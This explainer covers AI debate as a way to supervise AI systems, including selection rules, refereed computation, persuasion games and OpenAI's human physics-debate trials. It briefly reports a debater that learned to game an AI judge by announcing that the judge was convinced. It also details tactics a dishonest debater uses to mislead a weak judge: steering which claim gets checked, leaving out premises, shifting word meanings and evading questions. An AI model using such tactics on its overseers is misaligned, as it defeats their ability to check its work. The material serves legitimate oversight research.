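# Who chooses the disputed subclaim in a recursive AI debate

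## How a recursive debate narrows to one claim

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict decides which of them is rewarded in training. In a recursive debate, each round narrows the dispute. One side supports its answer with several smaller claims, the debate moves to one of these, and that claim is supported in the same way, until the point at issue is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge never sees most of the argument, so the outcome depends heavily on which smaller claims the debate moves to. Researchers have proposed leaving this choice to the opponent, the side under attack, a side that gives something up for the right to choose, a coin flip, or a weighted lottery.

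Developers commonly train language models by having people compare outputs and pushing the model toward the ones they prefer. This stops working when the raters cannot tell a good output from a bad one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one. But if a second AI picks out a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly judge whether the criticism is right.

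The second AI might also be mistaken, or lying. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced the method, starts from the problem that an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, the alleged flaw can have flaws of its own, and so on. It proposes that two agents criticize each other until the judge has enough information to decide. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge picks a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Nobody assigns sides, so the two may give the same answer. Developers would train the agents by self-play, and afterwards could use the model's answers without holding a debate.

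*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on the hope that training will make the systems honest if the rules of the game favour honesty. Whether the rules favour honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

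Some recent evidence suggests that an exchange of arguments can make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports training runs in which an AI judge supplied the reward. In some runs one debater spoke alone, in others a second debater replied, and in others the first debater then answered that reply. When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding the first debater's answer raised accuracy nearly to the level the ordinary judge reached with only the second debater's reply. The debater who spoke alone instead learned tricks, such as announcing that the judge was convinced.

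### Claims, subclaims and leaves

The debater who puts forward an answer with its supporting claims is the defender, and the one who disputes it is the challenger. Papers usually call them Alice and Bob, hence "she" and "he". The defender's list of subclaims is a decomposition, meaning that the truth or falsity of the subclaims together determines whether the claim above them is true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call the rule for combining them an aggregator and assume that all parties accept it before the debate starts. The classic rule is AND, under which the claim is true if every subclaim is true, and a single false subclaim defeats the argument. The claim that a statistical assumption is justified might instead rest on a majority of the published papers in a field, in which case a few bad papers may not change the result.

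A leaf is a claim small enough for the judge to decide directly. In the theory, the judge is replaced by an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to a short question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the most mechanical route to a leaf, which starts from a written record of every step in a computation. The claim that the whole record is correct splits into two claims, one about each half, and each of those splits again in the same way. It takes about twenty splits to get from a record of a million steps to a single step, which the judge checks.

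If the leaf is false, the defender's argument for the original answer fails, because her argument at each level needs every subclaim she listed. (A true answer can have a bad argument, but an honest defender of a true answer has no reason to include a false subclaim.) A true leaf in a million-step argument proves nothing by itself about the 999,999 steps that no one looked at. The judge can treat it as a sign that the rest is sound only by assuming that the challenger could have gone anywhere, wanted to win and knew where to look. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best opening move depends on the entire tree of possible games, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about it. The game would be evidence of very little if one of the players had been trying to lose.

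The crux is the subclaim the debate moves to, and the selection rule is the part of the protocol that determines who or what picks it.

### The opponent attacks where he likes

In the 2018 proposal, the opponent chooses the disputed subclaim. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers, and *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, uses a version small enough to follow by hand. The defender claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and because her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too. She says there are five up to 10. There are four, so the opponent picks that half. The defender divides that half again and claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10. The judge can check those five numbers and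 find that only 7 is prime.

The same procedure works for ranges too large for anyone to search. There are 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* binary digits, and a debate over that range needs about *n* rounds. The judge only adds and subtracts during the rounds, then checks whether a single number is prime at the end.

A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where speakers lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. Debaters also may not change their answers. In the paper's holiday example, one agent proposes Alaska and the other answers with Bali. If the first then says "Hawaii", it loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Without these two conventions, the debate would have to cover the whole tree of arguments instead of one path through it.

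The paper warns that human judges may have trouble with this convention. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one weak one may still believe the moving one after the weak one is refuted. The convention also fits poorly with cases built on many pieces of weak evidence, where no single piece has to be right. For those cases, the paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated that confidence.

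### Why his choice stands for "every subclaim"

To analyse the game, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a function *H* that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as its input grows. *H* takes in the question *q* and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. If Alice speaks alone, she succeeds when there exists a statement *x* that *H* accepts:

∃x H(q, x)

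Once Bob may answer, she needs an *x* that survives every reply *y* he could make:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further round adds another pair. In a recursive debate under AND, *x* is a list of subclaims and *y* is the subclaim that Bob attacks. The original claim holds if there exists a list such that, for every subclaim on it, there exists another list, and so on until every branch ends in a leaf that the judge accepts.

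The debate examines only the subclaim Bob picks, but his choice still tests whether every subclaim is true. Bob wins by picking a false subclaim and knows which ones are false, so he will pick one if the list contains any. Alice is therefore safe only if every subclaim is true. If Alice made the choice instead, "for every subclaim" would become "there exists a subclaim". Every quantifier in the formula would then be "there exists", and she would only have to show that some leaf under her answer is true.

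The formula also explains how much a debate can decide in principle. Computer scientists sort problems by the resources they require. A computer can solve problems in the class P, and check proposed solutions to problems in NP, in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A polynomial-time judge who listens to a single advocate can decide questions in NP. Irving and colleagues prove that the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE by hearing a debate with polynomially many alternating statements and the best possible play on both sides. Someone who can check only small things can therefore get the right answer to questions whose full justification would be far too long to read.

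A debate protocol is complete if an honest defender of a true answer can win, and sound if an honest challenger of a false answer can win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states both conditions as probabilities. Whatever an honest debater's opponent does, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*. If nothing in the game is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0.

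The 2018 result has both properties if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is right about leaves. The definition limits the judge's time but not the debaters', an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong. For the selection rule, it means that Bob always knows which subclaim is false, whereas real debaters may both be sure that a list contains a flaw and still be unable to find it. The theorem's judge is right about leaves because the proof picks an *H* that fits the problem. A human judge makes mistakes, and a debater who picks the crux can look for them. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect any trainable system to reach all of PSPACE.

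### A pull request with one false subclaim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before it is added. An AI that wrote the code defends it, and an AI reviewer narrows the dispute from a function, to one call that the function makes to an outside library, to which version of that library the production system runs. A human can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

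Suppose that a defender claims that a pull request is safe to merge, and that the claim is false. She supports it with four subclaims, joined by AND:

1. The automated tests pass on the new code.
2. The change leaves stored customer records untouched.
3. The new code works with the version of the payment library on the live servers.
4. No other program uses the function that the change deletes.

The live servers run an old version of the library that lacks a feature the new code needs. The tests pass because the test machines have the newer version. Subclaim 3 is therefore false, and the next customer who tries to pay will get an error message. The other three subclaims are true.

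If the challenger chooses, and knows all this, he picks the defender's claim about the library. To support it, she says that the library's documentation describes the feature and that the documentation matches the version on the live servers. He picks the second statement. The judge compares the two version numbers and finds that they differ, so the challenger wins. Different support would not have helped her, because under a valid decomposition true statements cannot together imply a false claim.

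If the defender chooses the subclaim instead, and whoever is right about the last claim still wins the debate, she can pick the claim that the tests pass. The judge runs the tests and correctly finds that they pass, so she wins the debate on the only claim that was judged.

A challenger who chooses the subclaim but does not know where the flaw is has to guess, and picks the library subclaim one time in four. The other three times, the debate moves to a true subclaim, the judge correctly upholds it, and the unsafe change is accepted. If the library subclaim itself rested on four subclaims, one of them flawed, and the challenger could not tell which, the chance of finding the flaw would drop to one in sixteen.

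| Who picks the crux | Merge unsafe, library subclaim false | Merge safe, all four subclaims true |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger who knows the flaw | Challenger wins | Defender wins |
| Challenger who guesses | Challenger wins one time in four | Defender wins |
| Defender | Defender wins | Defender wins |

In this example, an honest defender of a safe merge wins no matter who chooses the subclaim, so completeness does not depend on the selection rule. Soundness does depend on it, because when the defender chooses, the verdict is the same for safe and unsafe code and the judge learns nothing from the debate. Any protocol that lets the defender choose must also change the scoring.

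### Four ways to steer

Agenda control is the influence a debater gains over a verdict by choosing, wording or listing the claims to be judged. When the defender picked the tests, she used the simplest form of it, choosing from a fair list. A selection rule can stop her from choosing, but she can still influence the verdict by how she words or lists the claims, even when the challenger chooses freely.

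She can instead leave the library off her list. The three remaining subclaims are all true, so the challenger loses whichever he picks. The false part is now her unstated assumption that those three are enough to make the merge safe. Barnes and colleagues saw this in debates between people about physics problems, where the dishonest side often broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true. The natural remedy is to let the challenger also attack the step from the list to the conclusion. Li and colleagues handle the problem in their model by requiring that the aggregator accept a list only if correct answers to the subclaims give the correct answer to the claim, and that people can easily verify this. That requirement is hard to meet for informal questions, because a judge who has never heard of the payment library will not notice that it is missing.

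The defender can also change what a claim means after the challenger has picked it. Suppose she wrote "the payment library supports this feature". This is true of the library's latest release, which is irrelevant to the live servers, but false of the version installed on them. She can say she meant the latest release if the challenger disputes the sentence, and the installed version if he disputes that it makes the merge safe. Barnes and colleagues liken this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold position and retreats to a modest one under attack. Shah and colleagues describe a related problem, path-dependent lying, in which a debater can call the same proposition true along one line of argument and false along another. One countermeasure is cross-examination, in which the challenger questions a copy of the defender that has no access to the later parts of the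 debate.

An early experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much a liar gains by not committing to a specific claim. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar could leave the digit open, and won if the classifier chose any wrong one, the honest program won only 74.4% and 59.7%. Revealing pixels is very different from arguing in words, but the size of the drop suggests that holding debaters to their claims matters a good deal.

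A cruder tactic is to evade the question. If the challenger asks which version of the library the live servers run, the defender might reply that the library has an excellent maintenance record, or ask what "run" means. In free-form debates at OpenAI, dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them, and judges struggled to track which objections had been answered. Explicit recursion makes evasion harder because each round concerns one named claim and the verdict rests on that claim.

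Having a third model rewrite both debaters' prose in the same neutral style would remove the advantage of eloquence, but it would not stop the four methods of steering the debate. Each method affects which claims the judge gets to decide, or what those claims commit the debater to, and a faithful rewrite has to preserve both. A debater can still point out that the tests pass, a list that omits the library still omits it, and an evasive reply is still evasive, even if it is shorter. "The library" also stays ambiguous unless the rewriter picks one meaning, in which case the rewriter is doing some of the steering.

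The available evidence on wording is indirect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), model judges had to find the faulty step in records of step-by-step work, and another model reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 of the records. Accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.6% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, changes too small to distinguish from chance. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) studied model judges in court cases. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the judges were less persuadable when the models arguing before them had been given the arguments from the original case. This suggests that the content of arguments matters as well as their form, though a follow-up test found only a small effect. Both results fit the view that a debater limited to plain style would keep much of its influence, but neither experiment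 measured what happens when a debater chooses which claim the judge examines.

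## Refereed computation and persuasion games

Before anyone proposed AI debate, computer scientists and economists had studied judges who can check only one point of a dispute. The computer scientists let a search procedure find that point. The economists compared rules for which arguments count and who picks the fact to check, and counted the wrong verdicts under each.

### Searching for the first disagreement

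In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) considered a client whose computer is too weak to run a program. The client gives the program to several servers and can work out the right result as long as at least one is honest, without knowing which. If two servers report different results, a referee has to find out which one is wrong without rerunning the whole program. Li and colleagues count this work among the antecedents of AI debate.

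A running program passes through a sequence of states, each consisting of everything the machine holds in memory at one moment. Each step turns one state into the next. If two servers start from the same state and finish in different ones, they must diverge at some step, and at least one of them got that step wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that the referee can find this step by repeatedly halving the range of disputed steps, and then rerun only that step.

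A state may fill many gigabytes, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash is a short value calculated from the data, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different states with the same hash. A server that sends a hash therefore commits to one state without sending the state itself.

Suppose a program takes 1,024 steps. The servers agree on state 0, where the program starts, and disagree on state 1,024. One of them made an error at step 700, and all its later states are wrong. The referee first asks for both servers' hashes of state 512. The hashes match, so the search moves to the second half. They differ at state 768, so the search narrows to the states between 512 and 768. They match at 640, differ at 704, match at 672, 688 and 696, differ at 700, and match at 698 and 699. Ten comparisons are enough because each one halves the range and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The referee now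 knows that the servers agree on state 699 and disagree on state 700, so it carries out step 700 itself and sees whose hash is right.

The referee needs only part of state 699. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a version for blockchains in which a server supplies only the pieces of memory that the disputed step reads or writes, with a short proof that they belong to the agreed state. The referee's work then grows with the logarithm of the program's length and of the size of its memory, but each server still has to run the entire program.

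The referee computes step 700 from what both servers have committed to, so neither server chooses it. The honest server only has to report its own states and does not need to know where the other went wrong. In the pull request, by contrast, a challenger who could not locate the flaw picked the right subclaim one time in four.

A dishonest server can still influence where the search ends, but it loses wherever that is. In the two-party protocol that Nehab and Teixeira describe, the servers at first commit only to their final states, and they can lie about the earlier ones when the referee asks. The server that erred at step 700 could report a false hash for state 512, and the search would end somewhere in the first half. The search always keeps a stretch that begins with a state both servers accept and ends with one they dispute. When only one step is left, the honest server has the correct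 next state, so the other server's different state must be wrong.

Such lies do cause trouble when there are more than two parties, because someone can claim the correct final result and then lose the dispute on purpose. An honest party therefore cannot let another party with the same answer represent it. Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making every party commit at the start to every state, through a single hash built from the hashes of all the states. Before the referee asks anything, the point where two parties first disagree is already fixed. In one of their tests, on a program of about 10 billion instructions, a single honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in a tournament that took 128 minutes.

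### What the search needs

The search works only if two honest servers always report the same state. Neural networks break this condition because computers round their results. In a common number format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so then subtracting 100 million leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can end up with different states. The search would then lead the referee to a step where nobody cheated.

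Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces every chip to perform operations in the same order. For a language model with about a billion parameters, the overhead on one type of chip was 58% for running the model and 67% for training it. On a smaller chip, it was 218% and 374%. Making honest parties agree exactly adds substantial overhead even when both run the same program.

The commitments also have to be binding, so that a server cannot change its account of a state once it sees where the dispute is going. Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, first searches for the training step on which two servers differ, then for the first operation within that step on which they differ. To prevent a server from giving one account in the first search and another in the second, Verde computes the hash for a training step from the hashes of its operations, and the referee checks that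 the operation hashes produce the step's hash.

Finally, the referee must be able to carry out any single step correctly. A weak referee cannot rerun a whole training step of a large model, so Verde narrows the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix multiplication. Rerunning one operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

The referee will still accept a wrong result if every server is dishonest. The method also requires a computation that the parties can follow step by step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) has two competing provers help a weak verifier assess models it can only query. It notes that the known protocols do not seem to apply directly to that setting.

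### Which replies should count

The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied disputes in which there is no program to rerun. In their model, from *Debates and Decisions* (2001), a listener has to choose between two options. Each of five equally important facts favours one option, and the listener wants the option that at least three of them favour. Two debaters know all the facts, and each always wants his own option to win. They can reveal only facts that favour their side, and they cannot lie about them.

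The listener has time for two arguments. With time for three, he could ask one debater to show three favourable facts. He announces beforehand which combinations of arguments will win, and the aim is to find the rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts over the 32 possible combinations of facts.

One of their illustrations concerns two television channels, A and B, and five expert reports, one for each weekday, on which channel is better. If only A's advocate speaks and any two reports in his favour are enough, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those where A is better on exactly two days. The listener can reduce this to 4 errors by requiring two reports from the same group of days, for instance two from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday and Friday. If both advocates have to speak at the same time, the best rule leaves 5 errors.

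The best result, 3, comes from letting A's advocate cite one report and B's advocate answer it with another. Only certain replies count:

| A's advocate cites | B's advocate wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If A's advocate cites Tuesday and B's advocate can cite neither Wednesday nor Friday in reply, the listener learns that A is better on all three days after hearing about only one. Monday is a weaker argument because, if B's advocate cannot answer it, the listener learns only that A is also better on Tuesday. The listener wrongly chooses A when A is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. He wrongly chooses B when A is better on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because B's advocate can then answer each of these.

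The reply is useful because B's advocate gives it after hearing the argument, and because the rule limits which days he may cite. If he could cite any day, he would nearly always have a reply.

Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that never gives a wrong verdict. A's advocate lists three days on which he says A is better, and B's advocate wins only by showing that one of them favours B. If A is better on at least three days, A's advocate has a list that B's advocate cannot refute. Otherwise, every list contains a false claim. This is the recursive debate's AND list with the opponent choosing the crux. Glazer and Rubinstein set the rule aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but in their model it produces fewer wrong verdicts than any rule under which the debaters only cite favourable facts.

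A rule like the one in the table would be hard to use in conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein consider five cities, two of them in the Far East, and rules that can be stated with only the terms "Far East" and "not Far East". The best such rule for an argument and a reply gives 7 wrong verdicts. Letting one side speak alone and present two cities from the same group gives 4. So an exchange is not always better than a monologue when the listener can apply only simple rules.

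People seem to judge a reply by the argument it answers. The authors asked 58 students whether Wednesday's report or Thursday's would better answer Tuesday's, and 69% chose Wednesday's, though the two were equally informative. A debater who cites Thursday's report instead appears to concede that Wednesday's favours the other side. The groups were small and the questions hypothetical, and the authors call for more experiments.

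### One reference to check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) removed the opponent. A speaker wants the listener to accept a request, whether or not it is justified, and may say anything. The listener can check one of the facts on which the decision depends. As before, the listener sets the rule in advance to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

One of their examples has three facts, each either good or bad, and the request is justified if at least two are good. In terms of the job interviews they use elsewhere, an applicant has held three jobs, and an employer wants to hire her only if she did well in at least two. He has time to call one of her former employers. The eight possible work histories are equally likely.

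If the applicant can pick any job for him to check, she needs only one good reference, so he wrongly hires everyone who did well in exactly one job. If he accepts references only from the first two jobs, he makes two wrong decisions. Under the best rule, he asks her to name two jobs in which she did well and tosses a coin to decide which to check. An applicant who did well in only one job can name it along with a bad one and has an even chance of passing. There are three such histories, so the expected number of wrong decisions is 1.5.

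| Who picks the job to check | Expected wrong decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| The applicant, from all three jobs | 3 |
| The applicant, from the first two jobs | 2 |
| A coin, from the two jobs she names | 1.5 |
| A rival who knows her record, from the two jobs she names | 0 |

The middle two figures are Glazer and Rubinstein's, and the others come from counting the same eight cases. The rival in the last row always picks the bad job if there is one, as B's advocate would pick the false day from a list of three.

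The authors prove that no rule without a rival can do better than 1.5. Compare an applicant who did well in jobs 1 and 2 with one who did well only in job 1 and one who did well only in job 2. Whichever job the employer checks before hiring the first applicant, at least one of the others could have told the same story and passed. The probabilities of a wrong decision for the three therefore add up to at least 1. There is one such trio for each history with two good jobs, and each history with one good job belongs to two trios. If *a* is the sum of the error probabilities for the three histories with two good jobs, and *b* the sum for the three with one, then

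a + 2b ≥ 3

and the total, *a* + *b*, cannot be less than 1.5.

A coin toss is not always the best choice. In another example, the speaker knows two numbers from 1 to 5, and her request is justified if they add up to at least 7. Under the best rule, she chooses which number to show, and the listener grants the request only if it is a 5. This gives the wrong decision for 5 of the 25 possible pairs, whereas checking one of her two claimed numbers at random would give 7 wrong decisions. Letting the side being examined choose can therefore work if the listener sets a high enough bar for what that side shows.

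Randomness is more useful when a single fact means little. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a judge who should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but who can question only one of them. With ten possible versions of events, there are 100 pairs of testimonies. If the suspect's lawyer reports what both witnesses said and the judge checks one of them at random, he makes 5 wrong decisions on average, compared with 9 under the best rule without randomness. If the judge should instead release the suspect only when the testimonies agree, his best rule is to refuse every request, which is wrong in 10 cases, because a random check would let each of the 90 unjustified requests through half the time.

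### From states to sentences

A debate in ordinary language can use the basic form of these rules. One side commits to a list of claims before something outside its control determines which claim the judge examines. An informed opponent is the best chooser in the economists' models, and a random draw can be used when there is no such opponent. Later protocols for AI debate use random selection in more elaborate ways.

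The search for a disagreement is harder to transfer to debate, because two servers running the same program produce matching sequences of states, while two debaters usually produce different arguments. A judge could ask both debaters to mark every subclaim on the defender's list as true or false, and then examine the first one on which they differ. In the pull request, this would lead the judge to the subclaim about the payment library if the challenger knew it was false. If he only suspected that something was wrong, he couldn't mark the subclaims reliably. An honest server can always calculate its next state, and Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters know every fact from the start, but an honest AI debater may not know which subclaims are true.

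A server that lied about state 512 could change which step the referee checked, but it gained nothing because the referee was equally reliable at every step. A human judge is more reliable on some steps than others, so a debater may gain by moving the dispute to a step where the judge is less reliable.

Words are also less definite than states. Two honest people can read the sentence about the payment library differently, much as two chips that both work correctly can give different results for the same sum. A hash would stop the defender from changing the sentence afterwards, but not from changing what she says it meant. Researchers at OpenAI used cross-examination to hold debaters to a meaning.

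## The physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. Two people who knew physics argued about a physics problem, one for the right answer and one for a worse answer, and a judge who knew much less had to pick the right answer. Barnes and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. If the team could find rules that rewarded human experts for honesty, the same rules might work for training AI systems.

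The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Suitable questions were hard to find because the debaters had to be sure of the answer, and attentive judges had to get it wrong often. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. While preparing the dishonest case for some other questions, the team found that the wording was vague and the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable.

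### Trial and error

At first, the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and the team showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team planned to compare the workers with people who had read nothing or only a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. Even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

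The team then dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for the judge to read the debate and decide. Rules that met this target would give honesty a clear advantage, and a few debates would usually show that a set of rules fell short. The team mostly tested the rules internally. When a debate went wrong, they tried to identify the cause, changed the rules and debated again. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes said of this work that "experiments is a slightly strong word".

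The published accounts describe which dishonest tactics worked and which changes seemed to help, but not how often judges were right under each set of rules. They are therefore better evidence about the tactics than about the remedies, since one debate can show that a tactic works, but a few debates in which it fails do not show that a rule has stopped it.

The team became more careful about judges as the work went on. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected judges who read closely but would still find the debates difficult. The team also added a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and could tell the debaters what a problem meant, but did not see the debate.

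### Steering a free-text debate

In theory, an honest debater who sees a flaw can keep pressing on it until the judge sees it too, but in free-text debates the dishonest debater could change the subject. In one debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question about two other cases, which delayed the answer and gave the honest debater something else to deal with. Many debates turned into two people repeating their most persuasive points.

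Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they had to spend the debate attacking a misleading breakdown of the problem than when they presented their own case and the other side had to attack it.

Barnes asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. A judge who knows no physics cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into, however carefully he reads. The debaters can tell, so the rules have to use their knowledge to determine where the debate goes next.

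### Claims and objections

The team replaced free text with rounds. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. The argument has to fit into 250 characters, including the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both then raise objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. An objection can dispute one claim or the way the argument fits together. Each debater has 250 characters for all their objections.
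3. Each debater concedes or contests each objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. The debate moves to one contested objection and the claim it disputes. This claim-objection pair is the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

The debate ends when no contested objections are left or after a fixed maximum number of rounds. The judge then looks mainly at the last round and decides whether its claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

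Simultaneous moves remove any advantage from going first or last, and both sides have to build a case as well as attack one. Objections to an argument's structure are meant to deal with misleading breakdowns, such as a case for merging the pull request that leaves out the payment library. Barnes and Christiano later made this kind of objection available in every round by including the question of which answer was better in light of everything the debaters had said in that round. The debate could move to that question as it could to any other.

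The judge also knew that exactly one debater was trying to be honest and helpful, so one clear lie was enough to settle a debate, and the judge did not have to weigh two large arguments against each other. Nothing guarantees that one of two AI systems is honest. Barnes and colleagues argue that assuming so is harmless if honest play beats every dishonest strategy under that assumption, because honesty is then the best strategy. They were less sure about training, where two lying systems may never learn that honesty wins if the judge does not reward the smaller lie.

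### Letting the dishonest side choose

The rules did not settle who should pick the claim-objection pair, and in the meantime the team let the dishonest debater pick it "in order to be conservative". The new format allows only contested objections to be picked. This prevents the move that won the debate for the defender in the pull request example, where it could choose the crux and moved to a true claim about the tests. An honest challenger has no reason to object to that claim, so the defender cannot pick it.

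She can choose any contested objection, whether it is his to her argument or hers to his. If he knows the facts and both sides' words have fixed meanings, he is right about every one of these pairs. She could keep the debate away from his objection about the library by conceding it, but her own argument would then include the admission that the new code does not work on the live servers. Choosing lets her take the debate to the pair most likely to confuse the judge.

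If honest debaters reliably won under this rule, they should also win when anyone else chose the pair, assuming the dishonest debaters had chosen well. A loss would be harder to interpret, because a better selection rule might have prevented it. The rule works only as a test, because someone must know which debater is dishonest to give that debater the choice. The experimenters knew because they had assigned the roles, but developers who train two AI systems do not know which one is lying. The team later tried other rules, including random selection and making debaters give something up to choose.

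### Words that change meaning after the choice

Once debates moved to specific claims, dishonest debaters began to exploit vague wording. The primes example was easy to follow because its ranges were exact. Suppose the defender instead supports "there are five primes up to 10" by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes between 5 and 10. The first claim is true, because 2, 3 and 5 are prime. The second is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the challenger disputes the second claim, the defender includes 5 and lists 5 and 7. If the challenger then objects that this counts 5 twice, the defender says that the second range starts after 5.

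The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement here is the volume that an object takes up below the waterline. More of the ice is underwater once the air has gone, but the air no longer keeps water out, and the two changes cancel. Whether each half of the argument holds depends on what "the iceberg" means:

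| "The iceberg" means | Its displacement increases | The water therefore spills over |
|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |
| Only the ice | True | Does not follow |

The argument fails under either meaning, but each half is sound under a different one. The dishonest debater can therefore switch to the meaning that makes the attacked half sound, so an honest challenger gains little from being free to choose the crux.

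The challenger could explain to the judge that the defender used the word differently in an earlier round, but this is hard to do in 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably, even for a concept as familiar as volume. The judge cannot rule against everyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters cannot define everything in so little space. If a word has only two possible meanings, the challenger can ask which one the defender intends. The problem is worse with unfamiliar concepts, when clearing up every ambiguity would take more text than the judge can read, so the defender always has at least two meanings left to choose from.

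### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes first considered making debaters list in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long because an opponent can take a debate in many directions. Paul Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. She suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that does not know what happened afterwards.

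Under the resulting rules, a debater can cross-examine his opponent instead of making an argument. He picks one of her earlier statements and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved just after she made that statement, answers in up to 200 characters. He can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

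In the iceberg debate, the challenger would ask a copy of the defender whether "the iceberg" includes the air. He can ask before he chooses which half of the argument to attack, and the copy does not know which half he has in mind, so it cannot choose the meaning that protects that half. If it says the phrase means only the ice, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the phrase includes the air, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the defender's copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

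The copy might still evade the question by replying that neither meaning is right or that the question is badly framed. The challenger can then rephrase it. If that fails, he can quote the evasive reply when the defender later relies on the same claim. Shah and colleagues describe a form of cross-examination that leaves less room for evasion, in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the context and asks whether a proposition is true or false. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a design that combines cross-examination with tools for inspecting the other debater's internal workings.

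The argument for cross-examination assumes that the challenger can predict what the copy of the opponent will say, and so can tell which half of the opponent's argument to attack. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of the same model, so that both have the same knowledge. Two copies can still spend their effort on different things, but Barnes told Filan that they would also share activations, the values a neural network computes while it runs.

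### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if a solution is exponentially long. It includes PSPACE and is probably larger.

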